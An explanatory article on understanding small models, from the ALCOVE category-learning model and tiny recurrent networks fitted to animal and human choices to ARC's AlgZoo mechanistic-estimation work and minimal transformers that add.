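The inner sum in the second formula is positive if example j pushes the outputs in the right direction. Suppose all squares belong to A and all triangles to B, and the current item is a black square. A remembered white square correctly pushes the outputs towards A and differs from the item in colour, so attention to colour falls. A remembered black triangle wrongly pushes the outputs towards B and differs from the item in shape, so attention to shape rises.

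The network learns the attention strengths and association weights, so researchers fit only four numbers to a person's choices: c, φ and the two learning rates, λ_w and λ_α. As in any model with a shared width and feature weights, c has a definite value only once the researcher has fixed the starting attention.

ALCOVE has no weight for pairs of dimensions, so it cannot learn to attend to a combination such as size plus brightness. Kruschke considers this a strength, because people also tend to take longer to learn categories whose boundary runs diagonally across two dimensions.

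### The six category types

The best-known test of ALCOVE uses an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961). The experiment had eight items that varied in three ways, such as shape, colour and size, with two values each. There are six essentially different ways to divide such items into two categories of four.

The original study had six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994), where each student learned two of the six types. A student finished after 32 correct answers in a row, or after 400 trials. The table gives the average error over all 400 trials, with any trials after a student finished counted as correct. It also shows how many of an item's three nearest neighbours (the items that differ from it in one way) share its category, averaged over the eight items.

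| Type | What determines the category | Neighbours in the same category | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One dimension | 2 | 1.0% |
| II | XOR of two dimensions | 1 | 3.2% |
| III | One dimension, with exceptions | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| IV | One dimension, with exceptions | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| V | One dimension, with exceptions | 1 | 7.5% |
| VI | All three dimensions equally | 0 | 14.3% |

The students found Type II easier than Types III, IV and V. If difficulty depended only on how similar the items are, Type II would be harder than Types III and IV and about as hard as Type V. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant dimension in Type II, which they can't do in Types III to V because all three dimensions matter.

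In the exemplar model, shifting attention between dimensions helps much more with Type II than with Type III. Suppose c is 6.33, the value that Nosofsky and colleagues obtained by fitting ALCOVE, and a total attention of 1 is divided equally among the dimensions. Items that differ on one dimension then have a similarity of 0.12, and the model answers correctly with probability 81% for Type II and 85% for Type III. Moving all the attention to the two relevant dimensions raises the Type II figure to 92%, but Type III gains almost nothing from any reallocation of attention.

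With four fitted parameters, ALCOVE accounted for 95.5% of the variance in the learning curves of all six types. It concentrated attention on one dimension for Type I and two for Type II, and spread it over all three for the others. When Nosofsky and colleagues switched off attention learning, the figure dropped to 85.3%. This version performed worse on Type II than on Types III and IV, and almost as poorly on Type II as on Type V, as expected from the neighbour counts. Three rival models accounted for 84.5% to 87.5% of the variance.

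The comparison is good evidence that a model of this task needs something like selective attention, but weaker evidence for the particular parameter values. When Nosofsky and colleagues also fitted ALCOVE with a criterion that gave more weight to very small error rates, the specificity fell from 6.33 to about 5.1, and the background-noise constant that replaced φ in their version fell from 0.011 to about 0.0009. The data and the model were the same both times, so the specificity of 6.33 depends on the fitting criterion and is not a fixed trait of the students.

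### Do the attention strengths measure attention?

Eye movements offer a check that doesn't depend on fitting choices. In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, Rehder and Hoffman (2003) gave each of 72 people a category problem of Type I, II, IV or VI. Each dimension was a symbol at one corner of a large triangle on the screen, so people had to look at a symbol to use it. By the end, 17 of the 18 people who learned Type I looked only at the relevant symbol, and 16 of the 18 in the Type II group no longer looked at all three symbols. Those who learned Types IV and VI kept looking at all three. ALCOVE learns these same patterns of attention.

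Averaged over the group, the number of symbols that people looked at in Type I fell gradually, as ALCOVE predicts, but only one of the 18 individuals showed this gradual shift. Fifteen followed a different pattern, which Rehder and Hoffman illustrate with one person. This person usually looked at all three symbols for 21 trials and then, from trial 22 onwards, at only the relevant one. The errors had stopped at almost the same moment. Averaging sudden changes that happen at different times produces a smooth curve, so a model can fit the average well but describe few of the individuals.

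Nosofsky and colleagues had also fitted averaged data. They thought this was reasonable because the distribution of individuals' error counts had a single symmetrical peak. But the number of errors a person makes doesn't show whether their learning was gradual or sudden.

Even where the strengths match what people look at, "attention" is too simple a description of what they mean. In *Gaze Insights into Partially-Encoded Representations of Objects and Categories*, Vance, Darby and Weichart asked whether the weights in Nosofsky's model describe how people decide or what they remember. Their 120 participants learned to sort imaginary organisms with five features. One feature always indicated the correct category, and the others were less reliable. The fitted model classed 74 people as attending mainly to the perfectly reliable feature and 28 as spreading their attention. The other 18 appeared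 to respond at random.

In a memory test, people who had spread their attention remembered all five features equally well, but those who had focused on the perfect feature were 15 percentage points worse at recognising the other four. The weights therefore reflected more than a strategy for deciding. When Vance and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with measurements of where people had looked, they found that the model also had to allow for features that people had never properly stored. A low weight can mean that someone remembers a feature but ignores it, or that they never took it in.

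### Recurrent networks with one to four units

ALCOVE can represent only the kind of learning that its designer built into it. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead used recurrent networks whose parameters had no meanings assigned in advance. A recurrent network carries the activity of its units from one trial to the next, so the units serve as its memory. After each trial, these networks received the action, its outcome and any reward, updated their units and gave a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusted the parameters to predict what the animal or person would do, whether or not that was the best choice.

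The researchers used eight datasets from six tasks. In the simplest, reversal learning, the subject repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is rewarded more often (70% versus 30% of the time for the monkeys), and the better action changes without warning. In the two-stage tasks, an action usually leads to one of two situations but sometimes to the other, and the reward depends on the situation.

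| Task | Subjects | Units in the best networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys; 10 mice | 2 |
| Two-stage task | 4 rats; 10 mice | 2 |
| Two-stage task with changing transitions | 17 mice | 4 |
| Reversal learning with three actions | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 |
| Four actions with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 |
| Original two-stage task | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 |

For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 classical models to the animal data and more than ten to the human data. Most were reinforcement learning models, which keep a running estimate of each action's value, or Bayesian models, which keep a probability for each hypothesis about which option is currently better. These models have 2 to 10 parameters, while a recurrent network with one or two units has 40 to 80, so the researchers compared models on trials not used to fit them.

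They also compared models that carry the same number of quantities from trial to trial. A network with one unit carries one quantity, as does a model that tracks only the difference in value between two actions. In the animal tasks, the networks predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of quantities. In the human tasks, networks with two to four units also predicted choices better than their classical counterparts, but the best predictions required more units, which makes those networks harder to interpret. In some cases the improvement was small.

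The extra parameters require more data. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one subject before it outperformed the classical models, and people in such experiments usually complete only 150 to 200. To reduce the number of trials needed from each subject, the researchers first trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects. They then trained a small network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the choices alone. For a typical mouse in the four-unit task, 350 trials were then enough, compared with 3,000 without the teacher. The teacher had also learned from the other mice, so a pattern in the small network may partly come from them.

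### Reading a one-unit network

The weights of these networks are of little use to a reader. In reversal learning, the one-unit network has a separate set of nine parameters for each of the four possible events (either action, with or without a reward), which makes 36 in total, plus the output weights. Some of the nine are offsets that the network adds together, so the data can't determine them separately.

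What matters is how each event changes the subject's preference. The network's preference for action A₁ over action A₂ is the log-odds

L = log( P(A₁) / P(A₂) )

A value of 0 means indifference, and a positive value means a preference for A₁. Ji-An and colleagues run the fitted network through the subject's trials, record L before and after each event, and calculate the change ΔL. They plot ΔL against L, with a different colour for each type of event. The network's whole memory is one number, so all the points for one type of event lie on one curve. They call the plot of four curves a phase portrait.

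A simple reinforcement learning model shows how to read such a plot. Suppose the values of the two actions are always equal and opposite, and the chosen action's value Q moves towards the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Let the learning rate η be 0.3, and let the log-odds L be 1.5 times the difference between the two values. The algebra then gives a straight line for each event. The table also shows what happens to a subject who starts at L = 1, which means choosing A₁ 73% of the time.

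| Event | Change in preference | ΔL at L = 1 | New probability of A₁ | Where the line crosses zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, reward | 0.3(3 − L) | +0.6 | 83% | 3 |
| A₁, no reward | −0.3L | −0.3 | 67% | 0 |
| A₂, reward | 0.3(−3 − L) | −1.2 | 45% | −3 |
| A₂, no reward | −0.3L | −0.3 | 67% | 0 |

The point where a line crosses zero is the preference that the subject would approach if the same event kept happening. Repeated rewards for A₁ move the preference towards L = 3, or a 95% chance of choosing A₁, and repeated trials with no reward move it towards indifference. The steepness of the lines is the learning rate. The two no-reward events share a line because this model responds to no reward in the same way whichever action came before it.

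A Bayesian model produces a different plot. It treats a failure of A₁ the same as a success of A₂, so the two events share a curve and no event leads to indifference. In this model, a surprising reward also has little effect on a subject who is already confident, whereas in the table the surprising reward, for A₂, causes the largest change.

The plot for one monkey resembled the reinforcement learning model. Failures moved the monkey towards indifference, surprising rewards caused large changes, and a failure of one action did not count as a success of the other. It also differed from the simple model in three respects:

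- The curves were bent, so the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was.
- The two no-reward curves separated at strong preferences. The effect of a failure there depended on which action the monkey had just taken, which Ji-An and colleagues interpret as a tendency to repeat choices that varies with the preference.
- The crossing points for the two rewarded actions were not symmetrical. Repeated rewards produced a stronger preference for A₁ than for A₂.

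None of the classical models in the comparison had these features. The researchers confirmed the features with separate tests. Some appeared in several animals and others in only one.

### From a network back to a classical model

With two units, the log-odds no longer describe the whole memory, so the researchers plotted the two units against each other and drew arrows to show how each event moves them. For the monkey, the units behaved like the values of the two actions. After a failure, classical models with forgetting let a value decay towards zero or some other fixed level. In the network, the value of the failed action instead moved towards the value of the other action:

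Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + η₀ (Q(other) − Q(chosen))

Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary reinforcement learning model. The resulting model has only four parameters, each with a stated meaning. It predicted the monkey's choices better than models with the usual kind of forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network. The researchers used the network to find a rule that nobody had thought to test, and a reader who accepts that rule can use the four-parameter model instead.

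Small networks fitted to behaviour in the two-stage task showed that a reward after an unusual transition made some rats and mice roughly indifferent between the actions, instead of strengthening a preference. No classical model produced this effect. It also tended to be stronger in animals that performed better (a correlation of 0.62), so it is unlikely to be an accident of fitting.

### Building the network to be readable

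Another approach is to leave the content of a network's memory open but restrict how the network can use it. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, give each memory variable its own small update network and pass every signal through a noisy channel. A channel multiplies its input z by a learned number m and adds random noise with a learned variance s. Training charges a cost for each channel:

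½ (m²z² + s − 1 − log s)

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1. The channel then carries only noise and is called closed. A channel with m = 1 and s = 0.01 transmits an input of 1 almost perfectly, but its penalty is 2.3. Training therefore keeps a channel open only if its information improves the network's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, the open channels form a diagram of which variables the network stores and what each one depends on.

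Here the noise variance has a meaning by design, much like the width for an input in automatic relevance determination. After training, researchers still have to work out what an open variable represents.

Miller and colleagues tested the method by training a network on 1,000 artificial sessions of 500 trials each, generated by a reinforcement learning program that tracked the values of two actions. The network used two of its five available memory variables. These closely followed the program's two action values, and each changed only after its own action. The method also recovered a program with different variables, one for the overall rate of reward and another for the preference between the actions. On data from rats, it predicted choices about as well as the best human-designed model. The number of open channels depends on how heavily the designer weights the penalty on them, so it isn't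 purely a finding about the rat.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues started with a classical reinforcement learning model and replaced its parts with neural networks, lifting one restriction at a time. Their data came from 862 people who made over 600,000 choices among four actions whose rewards drifted. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, compared with 25% for guessing.

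| Model | What it can do | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | Updates the value of the chosen action with a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Same structure, but learns the formula | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Also takes the other actions' values into account | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Keeps a separate memory of past rewards and past actions | 68.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | No restrictions of this kind | 68.3% |

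The second row gives the most informative result. RL-ANN could have learned any formula for updating a value from its old level and the latest reward, but the one it learned was close to the classical formula and improved on it very little. Changing this formula therefore can't fix the classical model, because the problem is what information the model keeps, so researchers don't need to test the many alternative formulas separately.

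Memory-ANN matches the unrestricted network but has separate modules. The researchers fed these modules a range of inputs and recorded the outputs. The reward module turned each reward into a value along an S-shaped curve, without using the action's previous value. The main pattern of activity in its memory controlled the curve's steepness, so the researchers interpreted this pattern as the person's current sensitivity to reward.

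In a third approach, a large language model writes candidate models as short computer programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fits each program to the data, scores it on held-out choices, and gives the best programs back to the language model as starting points for new versions. On data from people, rats and fruit flies, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written by hand. A program's variables and formulas are explicit, so readers can see what it computes without a phase portrait. But a variable name chosen by the language model, such as "value", is no better evidence of what happens in the subject than one chosen by a psychologist.

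### Is the mechanism the subject's own?

A model can predict choices accurately without working the way the subject does. Memory-ANN and the ordinary recurrent network are equally accurate, but only Memory-ANN keeps rewards and actions in separate modules. We can't infer from accuracy alone which arrangement people have, although it is informative that separating the two doesn't reduce accuracy.

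Summaries of behaviour can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Ji-An and colleagues examined an artificial agent that had learned to maximise reward in a two-stage task. Its phase portrait resembled that of a Bayesian model, with small deviations that depended on the order of past events. Earlier researchers had instead concluded from the agent's choices that it planned ahead using a model of which action leads where.

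A one-unit phase portrait is better justified than most interpretations because its axes are log-odds of choices. Two one-unit networks that make the same predictions have the same portrait, whatever their weights, which avoids much of the ambiguity that affects individual parameters. The portrait describes how the monkey's preference changes after each event, but it doesn't show that the monkey's brain stores that preference as a single number. Two-unit networks are more ambiguous, because a different network could mix the quantities held by the two units and still make the same predictions. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by connecting each unit to only one action.

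Recovery tests address part of the problem. Like Miller and colleagues, Ji-An and colleagues ran such a test, fitting their networks to artificial reinforcement learning and Bayesian agents. The best network predicted choices as well as the model that had generated them, and had the same number of memory variables. So if an animal used one of these strategies, the method could probably find it. The tests are less reassuring about strategies the networks can't represent, and the equations of a one-unit network limit the curves it can produce.

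Differences between people can also look like learning within one person. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, and a network with a rich memory can use someone's early choices to adjust its predictions to that kind of person. This might explain some of its advantage over the classical model. Additional analyses suggested that it did not explain the main results, but Eckstein and colleagues accept that both differences between people and learning within each person may contribute.

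The best evidence comes from measurements that the model was not trained to predict, as eye movements were for ALCOVE. Memory-ANN was trained only on actions and rewards, but its measure of reward sensitivity also predicted how quickly people responded. This relationship held for changes within the same person, so it was not just a difference between fast and slow people. This suggests that the measure tracks something real about the person's state, but a third factor, such as growing confidence or tiredness, could affect both response speed and reward sensitivity.

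## Small networks whose weights were given no meaning in advance

A phase portrait describes a small network through its outputs, without explaining its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, set out to explain the weights. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The design gives none of the weights a meaning. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it does not fully understand one with 432, despite a lot of work.

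The networks that find the second-largest number are recurrent. They read n numbers one at a time and update d hidden units after each:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU( W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

logits = W_oh hₙ

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The network produces one logit for each position, counted from 0, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. W_hi contains d weights, W_hh contains d² and W_oh contains nd, and the network has no offsets. The table shows the three networks that ARC describes in detail. ARC measured their accuracy on inputs drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution.

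| Numbers to read | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

The last hand-built network has 22 hidden units, and so 726 parameters.

### Ten parameters, worked in full

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Call the two hidden units u and v. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged, so ARC began by rescaling both units to make their input weights exactly +1 and −1. When the network reads a number x, the units then change as follows:

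u ← max(0, x − pu + qv)

v ← max(0, −x + ru − sv)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The answer depends only on the difference between the logits:

Δ = logit₁ − logit₀ = Bv − Au

A and B are positive, and each is the combined size of two output weights. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

After the first number, u = x₀ and v = 0 if x₀ is positive, and u = 0 and v = −x₀ if it is negative. Substituting these values into the second update divides the possible inputs into six regions, with a different linear formula for Δ in each:

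| First number | Region | Units that are on | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | x₁ > r x₀ | u | −A(x₁ − p x₀) |
| Positive | p x₀ < x₁ < r x₀ | u and v | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Positive | x₁ < p x₀ | v | B(r x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | x₁ > s x₀ | u | −A(x₁ − q x₀) |
| Negative | q x₀ < x₁ < s x₀ | u and v | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Negative | x₁ < q x₀ | v | B(s x₀ − x₁) |

The network makes no mistakes where only one unit is on. In the first row, x₁ is larger than r x₀, and r is at least 1, so x₁ is the larger number. Since p is at most 1, x₁ is also larger than p x₀, so Δ is negative, which is correct. The other three rows work the same way.

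The network can make mistakes only in the two regions where both units are on, because those regions contain the line x₀ = x₁. In each region, Δ changes sign exactly on that line if its two coefficients have the same size. This requires Ap + Br = A + B in one region and Aq + Bs = A + B in the other. ARC found that the trained network's coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The error rate follows from geometry. If the coefficients differ by a small fraction ε, the network's boundary is tilted away from the line x₀ = x₁ by an angle of ε/2 radians. In each of the two regions, the network gets the wrong answer for inputs in the wedge between the boundary and the line. Together the two wedges cover ε of the circle's 2π radians. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is ε/(2π). With ε = 1/2,048 this is about 1 in 13,000, very close to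 the rate ARC measured by running the network.

The analysis also shows that setting p, q, r and s to 1 and the output weights to 1 and −1 gives a perfect version of the network, with logit₀ = u − v and logit₁ = v − u. For example, if the inputs are 0.5 and 1.2, then u = 0.5 and v = 0 after the first input, and u = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and v = max(0, −1.2 + 0.5) = 0 after the second. The logits are 0.7 and −0.7, so the network picks position 0, where the smaller number is. For any pair of inputs, the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

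Other weights also make the network perfect. When A = B, for example, p = s = 0.5 and q = r = 1.5 satisfy both equations. A reader who looked at p alone would learn little, because the network's accuracy depends on a balance between several weights.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC calls a figure like 1 in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate because it is derived from the weights, not from the network's performance on examples. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, or of its accuracy, which is closely related. A mechanistic estimate can be crude. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore uses two tests to judge the quality of an estimate.

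One way to test a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. The mechanistic method passes if its squared error is no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is a, the expected squared error of sampling after N runs is a(1 − a)/N. For the 432-parameter network, each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 1,000 runs give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. The ten-parameter analysis passes easily because it needed only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

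A method's estimate could be close for one network by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change its accuracy substantially. Averaging over networks trained from different starting points is a better check but takes more compute.

The other test, surprise accounting, asks how much coincidence remains after the explanation. ARC measures this in bits. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could equally well have been negative, costs one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ costs about 11. If the actual accuracy is still unexpected given the estimate, that adds more bits. For the ten-parameter network, the estimate is almost exact, so nearly all the surprise comes from the checks:

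| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient of Δ is larger in each region with one unit on | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two regions with both units on | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The formulas for Δ make the third check unnecessary. In the first region, for example, the coefficients are Ap and A, so comparing them only tests again whether p is below 1. About 36 bits would therefore be enough.

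ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients in those two regions almost equal. Nobody has measured the amount of optimisation, so the comparison is rough. The test is more useful for rejecting bad explanations. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit on the optimisation, and if each weight takes 32 bits, the limit for the 432-parameter network is 13,824 bits. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so an explanation that checked every region of a much deeper network would far exceed that network's limit.

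### From 32 parameters to 432

The network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input. Even at this size, ARC considers a region-by-region explanation inadequate. ARC instead uses approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce both the computation and the number of surprising checks. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries, need different amounts of computation, and roughly match the results of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of that than it is for the ten-parameter network.

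For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for small groups of units that depend only on one another. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 form such a pair. Writing a and b for their values, the weights are close to those in these updates:

a ← max(0, a + b)

b ← max(0, x − a − b)

Together the two units store the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. To see why, suppose that a + b equals this running maximum, M. When the next number x arrives, a becomes M and b becomes max(0, x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M. Their new sum is the larger of M and x, which is the new running maximum. The sum starts at 0, so the argument applies at every step:

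| Number read | a (unit 2) | b (unit 4) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Units 6 and 7 use this pair. Unit 7 is approximately max(0, a + b − x), which is how far the newest number, x, falls below the largest so far. Unit 6 is max(0, a − x). Because a is one step behind, unit 6 gives the same gap with the previous number left out. When the network above reads 0.7, unit 7 is 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 and unit 6 is 0. They differ because the previous number, 1.1, is the largest so far.

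Unit 1 adds units 2, 4 and 6 and subtracts unit 7 and the newest number. This gives a similar gap, but with the number two places back left out. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten.

The other eleven units are harder to analyze than these five, because most of them connect to many units at once and so can't be studied in small groups. ARC has not matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network, so the hand-built network's 99% accuracy is no evidence that the trained one works the same way. The derivations also treat weights that are close to 1, −1 or 0 as if they were exactly those values. The resulting errors grow as one unit's description builds on another's, and the analysis doesn't track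 them. The analysis therefore explains several features of the trained network, but not why its accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 85% or 99%.

### What readers have found since

ARC published the network with a challenge to find a method that estimates its accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method should also work on five more networks with the same architecture that were trained from different random weights. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

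Two people posted partial readings in the discussion of *AlgZoo*. One fitted a formula to units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Before the newest number is added, the input to each unit is close to

αM + β max(0, S)

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and α and β depend on how many steps ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance overall, and about 95% in some subsets. It is consistent with ARC's account of unit 6, for which α = 0 and β = 1 if the latest number was the largest, and α = 1 and β = 0 otherwise. But the reader had not worked out how the weights produce most of these patterns, and had not studied ten of the other units at all.

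The other reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero. The network then got every answer right, which suggests that its usual mistakes come from interference from the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any unit greatly reduced the accuracy. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and that the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates cases where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does.

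ARC asked in reply whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then recorded which units are on at each step after a large input. Once this pattern is fixed, every step is linear, and the steps combine into one matrix for each pair of positions. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% in the opposite order.

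This is a big simplification, but it doesn't answer the challenge. The calculation follows only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when those are the only inputs, so the calculation can't predict how often the network fails on ordinary inputs. As of early December 2026, neither people nor AI systems seem to have found a successful method.

ARC has meanwhile turned to untrained networks, which it considers a simpler starting point. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a layered network with random weights without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares this work to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following the network through training, to be much harder.

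ARC also worked with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions, to set up a public contest on random networks. The prize pool was $100,000. The final round used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The round's computing budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each network, so sampling was a strong baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

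### Does an explanation have to predict accuracy?

Someone who understands how the running-maximum pair works knows something true about the network, even if they can't estimate its accuracy from it. An engineer could use this knowledge to choose which units to edit, and a teacher could use it to explain how a recurrent network stores a maximum. Requiring an explanation to give an accuracy estimate seems to leave this knowledge out. It might also mean accepting a long calculation that predicts the accuracy very well but doesn't help anyone understand how the network works.

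ARC largely accepts the second point, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". On the first, it argues that people disagree about what counts as full understanding, and that a numerical test shows whether an explanation has left out something important. For example, the leave-one-out maxima seem central to how the network works, but without an estimate nobody can say how much of its 95.3% accuracy they account for.

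But more than one explanation can pass the test. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for tiny logic networks, and two different explanations of a network could predict the same accuracy.

ARC's main reason is practical. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that is trained to produce fewer outputs that a detector classifies as catastrophic. This training requires an estimate of how often such outputs occur, which is hard to measure if they are very rare. If a system fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that an estimate based on the learned algorithm could reveal the risk before any failure has occurred. Predicting how often something happens is exactly what an explanation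 has to do for this purpose, though not for editing a network or for teaching.

A weakness of ARC's approach is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so it forbids assuming that two units are always correlated because they were correlated in 100 examples.

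ARC spent about six months on a conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better, so that its squared errors had a finite sum. This property is easy to state precisely, and if the conjecture were true, researchers could have searched for methods that have it. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which refutes one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false.

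The counterexample does not refute ARC's weaker principle that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable information about the network's structure. Hilton and colleagues call the result only a small setback for the overall research programme. They also think it was a mistake to spend a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems were likely to be able to solve soon.

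### Modular addition and compact proofs

Researchers had tried to understand small networks completely before AlgZoo. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task had learned to use rotations. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, and combines two numbers with the identity

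cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The logit for each possible answer c is then roughly a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), each with a different frequency w. Every term is largest when c is the right answer, and the terms partly cancel when c is wrong. The researchers proposed this interpretation after inspecting the trained network, then tested it, for example by removing the frequencies they thought the network used.

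This account of modular addition is much more complete than any account of the 432-parameter network, perhaps because modular addition has a neat mathematical structure that networks can learn to use. ARC mentions this work, along with studies of networks that check whether brackets match, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's own definition.

Jason Gross and colleagues came closer to ARC's standard in 2024 with what they called compact proofs. They studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works, and usually gives a weaker guarantee. The length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee together measure how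 useful those facts are.

The many small deviations from the ideal algorithm were a major obstacle. Each may be harmless, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push the output in the same wrong direction. A mechanistic estimate can be based on the assumption that they mostly cancel, unless the weights show otherwise. It can therefore come closer to the true accuracy, but it comes with no guarantee.

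### The smallest transformers that add

Ordinary addition allows a direct comparison of weights chosen by a person with weights learned in training. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) examines a one-layer transformer trained to add, and reports that the network handles the digits in parallel streams and uses different algorithms for different positions.

In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when he gave the problem to two AI coding agents, which trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. The contest ranks trained networks separately from those with weights set by hand.

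To add two numbers, a network has to pair up the matching digits, add each pair and pass on the carry. Pairing can be very simple. If the input is ten digits, a plus sign and ten more digits, matching digits are 11 places apart, so a wave that repeats every 11 places has the same value at both. Carrying is also simple if the network writes the lowest digit first and can read its earlier output. A pair of digits produces a carry exactly when the digit written for it is smaller than the pair's sum. For 7 + 5, the network writes 2, which is less than 12, so there is a carry.

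The smallest networks use ideas like these. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI agent took eight minutes to design a five-parameter network that does addition. The network has a single attention layer, a wave of period 11 to mark positions, and a gate for the carry. It got all 10,010 test additions right. The previous record was ten parameters by strict counting, or six by a disputed count.

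Trained networks need more. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, describes one with 57 parameters, all learned from random starting values, that is also right on all 10,010 additions:

| Part of the network | Parameters | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embedding | 3 | Places the digits 0 to 9 at equal steps along an arc |
| Special positions | 6 | Mark the equals sign and the place of the final carry |
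| Attention projection | 12 | Decides which positions attend to each other |
| Phase angle | 1 | Makes queries differ from keys |
| Attention output | 10 | Passes on what attention has gathered |
| Hidden layer | 10 | Helps to detect carries |
| Shared output matrix | 10 | Has three jobs at once |
| Normalisation | 5 | Rescales the five internal numbers |

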